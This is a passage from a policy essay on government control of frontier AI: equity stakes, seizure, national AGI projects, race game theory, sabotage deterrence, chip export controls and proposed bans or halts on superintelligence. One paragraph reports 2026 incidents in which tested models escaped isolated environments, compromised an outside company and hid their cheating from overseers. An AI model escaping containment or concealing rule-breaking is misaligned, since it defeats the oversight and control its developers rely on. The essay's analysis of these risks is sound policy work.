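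How much control they would have is less obvious. American Action Forum, a policy institute critical of the bill, points out that companies would have to pay with newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares owed half that number in tax, it would issue 50 new ones, and the public would hold 50 of 150, or a third. For the public to own half, the company would have to issue 100. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any motion that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other vote to pass one. If it held only a third, the other shareholders could outvote it on most questions.

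Directors and managers, not shareholders, usually decide whether to train or release a model, so board seats may matter more than the size of the government's stake. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each company's board, but the bill's summary mentions only voting shares. Without seats, the commission would have to influence releases indirectly, mainly by helping to choose the directors.

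Making annual payments to the public could also reduce the public's voting power in the companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. Companies that are still investing heavily may pay no dividends, in which case the fund would have to sell shares, and the votes attached to them, to raise the cash. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, a half stake would shrink to about 30 percent after ten years. The press release also says that companies would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund's value and the payments would still fall with the share price.

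Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but reported that the general idea of sharing AI profits has supporters in both parties and in the industry.

### Emergency powers and seizure

Emergency powers let a government direct a company without buying it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows a president to put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and to direct scarce materials. Applied to AI, it could let officials decide who gets computing power first. Hegseth's threat went further because he wanted to use the Act to remove restrictions from a product. It is doubtful that a power to prioritize deliveries extends to redesigning the product.

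In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news outlet Zeteo, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants to use the same Act for a full takeover. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He argues that the public cannot see inside the laboratories, so it cannot tell whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud by exaggerating what they have, and that they should not be left in charge in either case. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would have regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because the threshold applies only to the power to block a model,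 and other laws against causing death would still apply.

Readers took Ackerman's column for a call to bail the companies out. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He contrasts this with France, which paid industry large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He sees the question as one of sovereignty, of whether the people or a few rich men rule.

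American law makes his plan very difficult. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and the amount could be enormous. Anthropic announced a valuation of $965 billion after a funding round. Congress could pass a new law to allow seizure, but it could not remove the duty to pay without amending the constitution or persuading courts that the property was worth little.

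### A single national project

In a national project, the government would decide what to build as well as who may use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for such a project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years. He argued that private laboratories could not keep their models and research secrets safe from Chinese spies, and that a start-up should not control a weapon of that importance. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarises his plan as a voluntary consortium of laboratories and cloud companies that the government would organise for national security.

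In remarks reported by Futurism during the Anthropic dispute, Altman said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. One technology journalist who discussed the remarks thought Altman did not want a takeover, at least for now, and it would be a mistake to read them as an offer to hand over the company.

Barnett and Scher mention several forms a project could take: taking over existing developers, setting up a separate state project, forming a public-private partnership, or backing one favoured company. The project might have one team or several competing ones. A government could attract developers with money, compute and help with security, or compel them by law. A partnership might begin with the limited aim of keeping an American lead and later become a state project if officials decide they want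 military dominance. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of national output in their peak years. The same share of the American economy today would be around $150 billion a year.

Under state ownership or direction, officials could decide which models to train, who may work on them, whether anyone outside government gets access, and whether domestic competitors may keep developing AI. They could also halt development. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, acknowledge that halting might be easier once one project has replaced several companies, because fewer developers would have to agree. If those running the project concluded that their plan was too dangerous, they could switch to building the technology for verifying a halt.

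### Seven things a project must get right

Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project could fail, roughly in the order in which they would arise. To succeed on its own terms, the project would have to:

1. keep its lead over China;
2. keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states;
3. avoid war, including a war that begins with sabotage;
4. get past technical limits, such as a shortage of compute or poor returns from using AI to do AI research;
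5. align the systems it builds;
6. turn its lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning military superiority that no rival could resist;
7. govern itself well enough to prevent an authoritarian power grab while remaining able to act.

If the project had a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of the seven tasks, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of succeeding at all of them would be about 48 percent (0.9^7). For a 90 percent chance overall, it would need about 98.5 percent at each. These figures are only illustrative. Barnett and Scher give no probabilities and think some of the tasks look very difficult.

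The tasks are probably not independent. A large lead gives the project more time for alignment work, so success at the first task makes success at the fifth more likely. But speed protects the lead while leaving less time to notice that a model is misaligned. Progress on the sixth task also makes the third harder, because a nuclear-armed rival would be most alarmed by the project getting close to a decisive advantage. If the failures always occurred together, the overall chance of success would be 90 percent. If no two ever occurred together, the seven 10 percent risks would add up to 70 percent, leaving a 30 percent chance of success. Without knowing how the tasks are linked, we can only place the overall chance between 30 and 90 percent. The 48 percent figure doesn't require independence if each 90 percent is the chance of success given that all the earlier tasks have succeeded, but such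 chances are harder to estimate.

Failures also differ in severity, since a technical limit on AI progress would waste the project's money, while misalignment could be fatal. A government that wanted only secure and well-aligned AI could drop the sixth task, which would raise the illustrative figure to 53 percent and make rivals less afraid. Several of the dangers, especially misalignment and proliferation, would also exist if private companies built the AI. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt confident plans for dominance, but a poor way to compare a national project with private development.

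### Three arguments for state control

The supporters of these measures want different things, and a design that serves one aim can defeat another.

| Argument | The problem | What the state needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Rivals or criminals may steal or misuse powerful models | Control over weights, staff and access, with a good deal of secrecy | Profits and public votes |
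| Distributive | A few owners may collect most of the gains from AI | A claim on profits, through shares or taxes | Control over models |
| Democratic | A few executives make decisions that affect everyone | Votes or vetoes, and public information about the models | Military command |

Aschenbrenner's case is about security, so a secret project would suit it, and it doesn't require paying anyone a dividend. Trump's proposed partnership is mainly meant to spread the money. Non-voting shares would be enough for that, and a tax might be too. Adam Thierer, a critic of government ownership, suggests broad taxes as an alternative in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and anyone who only wants to spread the money has little reason to reject them.

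Some advocates of state ownership want democratic control of AI as well as money. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) point out that the founders of both companies feared what commercial pressure would do to AI, then gave in to it. They propose that the government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, and align the models to democratic values. Compensation would also cost much less after a collapse. In Italy, the Five Star Movement wants state-run AI so that large technology companies do not influence public institutions. Il Foglio replies that independence from foreign companies is a separate aim, which private Italian or European developers could also meet.

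Senator Sanders combines the distributive and democratic arguments in one bill, and Ackerman combines the democratic argument with a fear of catastrophe. The hardest arguments to combine are those for democracy and security, because voters can't judge a project they aren't allowed to know about. A small committee of legislators with access to secrets might help, as one does for intelligence agencies, but it would give the public much less control than either Sanders or Ackerman describes.

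### Objections and replies

Thierer opposes both outright ownership and equity stakes because he thinks market competition reveals which ideas work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and established companies would learn to influence them. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and a government might have protected their older rivals. Reason similarly notes that many people thought Facebook was too dominant to remain an ordinary company, and that younger users then left it.

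This objection is weak against a small passive stake, which requires no such choices, but much stronger against the Sanders bill. If a start-up were approaching $200 million in AI receipts, one more good year could dilute its owners by a third or a half, so they would have reason to sell the company first or keep it small. Supporters of a national project can reply that the frontier already has few competitors because training costs so much. But replacing those few developers with one would still leave nobody to try what officials have rejected.

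A state that owns part of an AI company has a reason to regulate it gently. Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without strict separation between those roles. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that reduced share prices by 10 percent would cost the public $700 billion on paper and put every household's dividend at risk. Kalash proposes keeping the fund away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI and limiting its votes. That would work well for sharing the wealth, but a more passive stake offers less to people who want public ownership in order to control what the companies do. Supporters of the Sanders bill therefore have to accept some conflict of interest.

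The most serious objection is that state ownership would concentrate power. David Sacks, who was the Trump administration's AI adviser, warns in Ma's report of a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, monitor citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thinks conservatives should fear this even more than a central bank's digital currency. A government can abuse AI without owning it, as China's rules for private chatbots show, and a private company could abuse it too. But state ownership would make it harder for a developer to refuse the government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and other customers. The head of a state laboratory who refused would probably lose the job.

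Davidson and Hadshar considered the extreme case of a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. Barnett and Scher report the paper's argument that power is likely to be more evenly spread if several projects exist, and call this possible but uncertain. The protection would disappear if one company got so far ahead that the others could not check it. Its unelected chief executive would then have great power. A government could also keep several teams inside a national project and give courts and legislators authority over it. Those safeguards would need to exist before the project had a decisive advantage, because afterwards its leaders would have less reason to accept them. The objectors have the better argument here, at least against a single project created in a hurry.

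Finally, a national project could intensify the race it was meant to win. Barnett and Scher expect other governments to see it as an attempt to build a threatening weapon, which could lead China to speed up or to sabotage American work. Private development looks more like ordinary business and provokes them less. Supporters reply that China is already competing and that a single project would end the race among American companies. The second claim is plausible, and ending that race might allow a more careful pace if the American lead were large. But the government would be replacing a commercial race at home with a more openly military one abroad, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on how rival states respond.

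## Does rivalry between states rule out restraint?

Opponents of restraint often argue that a country that slows AI development only hands the lead to another. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that acting alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Its example was Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a superintelligence plan with over $53 billion of investment soon after the call for a ban.

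Some company heads describe a similar problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

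| Choices | No risk of disaster | 10% chance of a disaster costing each side 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2, other −2 |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

Without the disaster, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of restraint usually have in mind.

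Suppose any racing, by one country or both, carries a chance q of a shared disaster that lowers each country's payoff by D. If either country races, both countries' expected payoffs then fall by qD, which the right-hand column sets at 2. A country whose rival restrains itself gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing, so neither has a reason to break mutual restraint. This holds whenever qD exceeds 1. If D is 20, for example, q must be above 5 percent.

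Mutual racing is also stable. A country that stops while its rival continues drops from −1 to −2, because it loses the race and still faces the same disaster. A worse disaster wouldn't change that choice, since it would lower both payoffs equally. The outcome therefore depends on trust. Restraint is the better bet when the chance that the rival will restrain is above 1/(qD), which is 50 percent here and 20 percent if q rises to 25 percent. Checking on the rival helps because it can raise confidence that the rival will restrain.

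Both governments also have to take the danger seriously. If one puts q at 10 percent and the other at 1 percent, the second expects to lose only 0.2 by racing, so it will race against a rival that holds back.

The game assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each instead added an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, a country that stopped alone would cut the total risk from 19 percent to 10 percent. That reduction is worth 1.8 points, more than the one point lost by falling behind, so a country would stop even if its rival kept going. The risks of accidents in separate laboratories might combine this way. But if the danger comes only from the most advanced system, stopping achieves very little for a follower, while a leader that stops delays the danger until somebody overtakes it.

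### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues build a fuller version of this game, in which a leader and a laggard each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. A state pauses whatever its rival does if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, and races if it fears defeat more. Between these two cases, the states face a game of trust like the one above. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

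In a model by Roussel and colleagues, states are most tempted to race when they are almost level. Pausing becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built. The researchers conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, although they admit that there currently seems to be little room for one. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban.

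*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It models a race in which the winner takes almost everything but a catastrophe would hit everyone. It finds that a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter racing, and even widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy a system at an expected loss. The simple game suggests a reason, since a player who is sure that the rival will race expects to face the disaster anyway and may as well try to win. The two papers therefore differ mainly over how much the loser loses and whether either side could believe that the other would stop, and a model can't settle either question.

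### What rivals know about each other

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

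If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this is above 1. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) therefore both reduce safety.

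The table puts numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at its maximum and μ at 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity would cut the 60 percent to 20 percent. Adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that cut corners is then less likely to win.

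In this model, making capabilities public is dangerous because rivals can see when they are close. The leading team's safety then equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) correct this result in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the best score always wins, but research also involves luck. The later model has two states and gives the first a winning chance of 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant, d is the first state's lead in performance and m is how decisive a lead is. A half-point lead wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and over 99 percent when m is 10. States cut more corners when small leads are decisive. It is more dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each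 to know only its own, but only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise, finding out that one side is far ahead makes both compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm of finding out that they are level.

The race for the atomic bomb illustrates the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and the Americans then spent heavily and pressed ahead despite safety worries. Frontier AI may be closer to the situation in 1942, since developers can predict fairly well how more compute will change a model's overall error.

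Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how strong it is. Fudenberg and Koh study the effect of knowing about a stop in a model of two firms, which they suggest may also apply to states. Each firm advances its technology until it stops for good, and the most advanced technology determines the risk of disaster. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from going on alone equals the added risk. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and then has no reason to continue. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster also becomes a stable outcome.

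Good monitoring is not enough without trust. In a version of the model where each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did, both keep racing until disaster if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or never stop. Somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Even faster detection removes this problem.

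### Deterrence without an agreement

States might also restrain each other without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In the two-country game without accidents, racing alone is less attractive if the other country might wreck the racer's project. If that would happen with probability r and leave the racer with nothing, racing alone would be worth 4(1 − r), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once r exceeds 25 percent.

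The threat works only if rivals see a dangerous project in time, the project is vulnerable to interference, and both sides know which activities will provoke a response. Hendrycks has proposed thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as one such activity. He expects this stage to last for months and to be visible from outside.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that any of these conditions holds. Research is automated gradually, so a state can approach the limit in small steps without ever clearly crossing it. General improvements in programming skill may also bring a model closer to the limit unintentionally. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It also expects interference to delay a project rather than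 defeat it, which may not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. States would then have to threaten targets other than AI, which would raise the risk of war. MIRI concedes that cautious leaders might hold back from a project that is likely to fail.

Other critics focus on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that AI lacks the clear limits and visibility that made nuclear deterrence effective, and that it would be hard to tell who was behind an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also finds progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, though one likely to slow AI rather than stop it for good. It warns that if states protected their projects well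 against covert interference, only the threat of open military attack would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage. They think threats of sabotage will come anyway, and that the right measures could turn them into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it doesn't show that governments could agree on a limit or detect when a rival crosses it. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at things that are easier to detect, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of compute. That would make deterrence more workable, but it would also stop much more AI development, which MIRI wants and Hendrycks and colleagues are trying to avoid.

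### Export controls

A leading country can also try to extend its lead by denying chips to its rivals. The racing models partly support this strategy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard with low capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

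But controls can also increase hostility, and China has called them malicious. If they lengthened the lead by 20 percent and raised enmity by 30 percent, the leader in the first model would become less careful. The relevant lead in that model is also the lead over the next team, which may well be another American company that the controls don't apply to. *The IAEA Solution* describes a nearly opposite policy, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology.

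The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since then it has both tightened and loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is about 18 months behind the company's best, with the government taking 25 percent of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reported that officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. By the end of May they had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Deliveries may be much lower, partly because Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying.

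Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that this remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to limit this access. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. American policy in December 2026 is stricter on rented chips than in autumn 2025, but looser on sales of chips below the top rank.

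Smuggling weakens all of these rules. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. A bill before Congress would require chips to report their location. Nvidia opposes the bill, although the company has already built the location-reporting technology.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has long argued that the export controls help China's own chip industry. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an investor site's digest of press reports, relays news that Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters and that several Chinese laboratories are extending the time between releases from six months to a year or more. The controls may be slowing Chinese developers now and making them less dependent on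 American chips later.

### How long is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model at the time and put it about eight months behind.

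Other measures make the race look closer. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* cites a Stanford finding that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, 1,503 to 1,464, on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. On Arena's chess-style scale, that 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Users' preferences may not reflect differences in difficult research or long tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 lost most of these tests, even though a developer is likely to choose tests on which its model does well.

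China may not be racing to build AGI. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry, health care and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. Alibaba's superintelligence plan suggests that some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and the government could change its goal if it came to see AGI as decisive.

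A lead of about seven months would let American developers spend a few extra months on testing and still be ahead, even if China did not slow down. It would be too short for a halt of several years. Chinese developers might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much, and a government considering a long unilateral halt would have to assume that they would eventually catch up.

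## What would halting or slowing frontier development require?

A government that wants to restrain AI development, alone or with its rivals, has to decide what should stop. Public debate often conflates four demands. Some people want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which could leave today's systems alone. Others want a halt to all frontier development. Others want a slowdown, in which development continues only as fast as testing and safeguards can keep up. Barnett and Scher propose an Off Switch, which would give governments the ability to stop development without requiring them to stop it now.

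| Demand | What triggers it | What it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | A law, passed before such a system exists | Systems beyond human ability in most fields | Nothing, or scientific consensus and public consent |
| Halt | A political decision | All work above a stated level | A date, new rules or solved safety problems |
| Slowdown | Capabilities outrunning safeguards | The speed of development | Safeguards catching up |
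| Off Switch | An emergency or a later decision to halt | Powers to monitor and stop dangerous projects | Nothing, since the capacity stays in place |

### How long each would last

Proposals differ most over what would end a halt. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes two appeals. An open letter of 2023 asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. That pause could have ended after six months without anyone learning anything. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported, would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, so the ban could last forever if scientists never agreed.

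Barnett and Scher's Halt would cover the development and deployment of frontier systems and last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a report by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, instead proposes measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including bans on AI that improves other AI and on systems able to break out of their environment. Governments would use the time to build international oversight that can survive rivalry between states. Researchers would lay the scientific foundations for very powerful AI under human control only after that oversight was in place.

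An Off Switch has no set end date. Barnett and Scher divide it into three capacities: responding quickly to an acute danger such as a rogue system, imposing a short pause, and sustaining a long moratorium. They think people who doubt their fears about alignment should still want it, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They concede that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and rely on careful design and shared enforcement to limit that risk. Building it would probably take months or more, even if world leaders agreed to it tomorrow.

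Two bills before Congress would create some domestic parts of an Off Switch. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Both would be useful against a model on a company's own servers, but neither would reach a foreign laboratory or weights that someone has already copied. They therefore fall well short of the worldwide capacity that Barnett and Scher have in mind.

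### The argument for buying time

The case for a halt has four steps.

1. AI systems will come to far surpass human experts, and competition will push companies to let them act with little supervision.
2. Developers cannot inspect the goals that a system acquires in training, and Barnett and Scher say nobody knows how to do so even in principle.
3. If such a system turned against its developers' interests, people might never regain control.
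4. The research needed to prevent this may take decades, so developers should stop before the danger point and take as long as the research requires.

Incidents in 2026 support the second step, on a small scale. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the models tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models, in Meta's case after a mistake in setting up a test. Developers evidently can't contain their current systems reliably. But they regained control each time, so the incidents provide little evidence about the third step, which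 concerns much more capable systems.

The fourth step depends on how much each year of waiting reduces the risk. Suppose AI would bring one unit of benefit a year for 100 years, unless a catastrophe at the start wiped out all of it. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, going ahead now is worth 90 units on average. A two-year halt that cut the chance to 5 percent would be worth about 93 units, which is 95 percent of the benefit from the remaining 98 years. A ten-year halt with the same effect would be worth only 85.5 units, less than going ahead now.

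Over 1,000 years instead of 100, the ten-year halt comes out ahead, at about 940 to 900. Counting the people a catastrophe would kill, as well as the benefits they would miss, also favours waiting. But even a short halt is a loss if it does not reduce the risk. People who expect extinction and people who expect a difficult but recoverable transition will therefore disagree about a halt even if they agree on how much good AI could do.

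People also disagree about how alignment research makes progress. If researchers learn mainly by studying the newest systems, a halt would leave them without new systems to learn from. Barnett and Scher would reply that the field understands even its present models very poorly, so there is plenty to study without building stronger ones. This seems right for the early years of a halt but less certain for a halt of several decades, since some problems may appear only in systems that nobody has built.

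### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary halt on other advanced AI.

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matched people would usually be called AGI, so this definition might have banned a product already on sale. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president thought the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as AGI. The definition in the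 sponsors' later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". It also covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The narrower wording still doesn't settle whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or who draws up the list of domains. Developers also learn most of what a model can do only after training it, so a developer might not discover that it had built a banned system until it had already committed the offence. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies.

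Accounts of the bill also differ on how it treats some warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes self-modification only as a sign to watch for. According to Crowell & Moring, the definition of superintelligence itself includes the ability to speed up AI research. Frontier models already write code for their developers, and a model doesn't need superhuman intelligence to deceive someone. A ban on these abilities could therefore forbid some current systems, while a duty to monitor them would not.

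The temporary halt has a clearer boundary: according to Stan, it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. If each Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 20,000, the size Amazon announced in 2023, would reach that total in about two weeks. The halt would therefore also cover systems well below the current frontier. Like any limit on training compute, it would not restrict gains made at inference.

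This halt would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition requires proof that anyone can control a frontier model. The department would judge safety after the halt, when companies would need to obtain a charter from it, submit plans before development and get approval before release.

An administration that opposed the law could fill the posts quickly and write weak rules, while one that wanted a longer halt could leave posts vacant. A halt that ended when a published safety standard was met would be harder to manipulate, but Congress would first have to agree on the standard.

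The ban on superintelligence has no end condition. A later Congress could repeal it, but the bill includes no process for scientists who had solved alignment to apply to proceed. On this point it is stricter than both the 2025 appeal and Barnett and Scher's proposal.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call it preferred "a more measured approach".

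Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of some AI legislation, but President Trump can veto it. In September he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he was using the word as a new name for AI in general. His remark is therefore strong evidence that he opposes a halt, but weaker evidence of his views on systems beyond human control.

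Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards are in place. Sanders's earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes protections against AI's dangers. Existing data centres could still train models, so the bill would slow development more than stop it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that British lawmakers are also seeking a ban on superintelligent AI, and ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries.

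### Pacing and freezing

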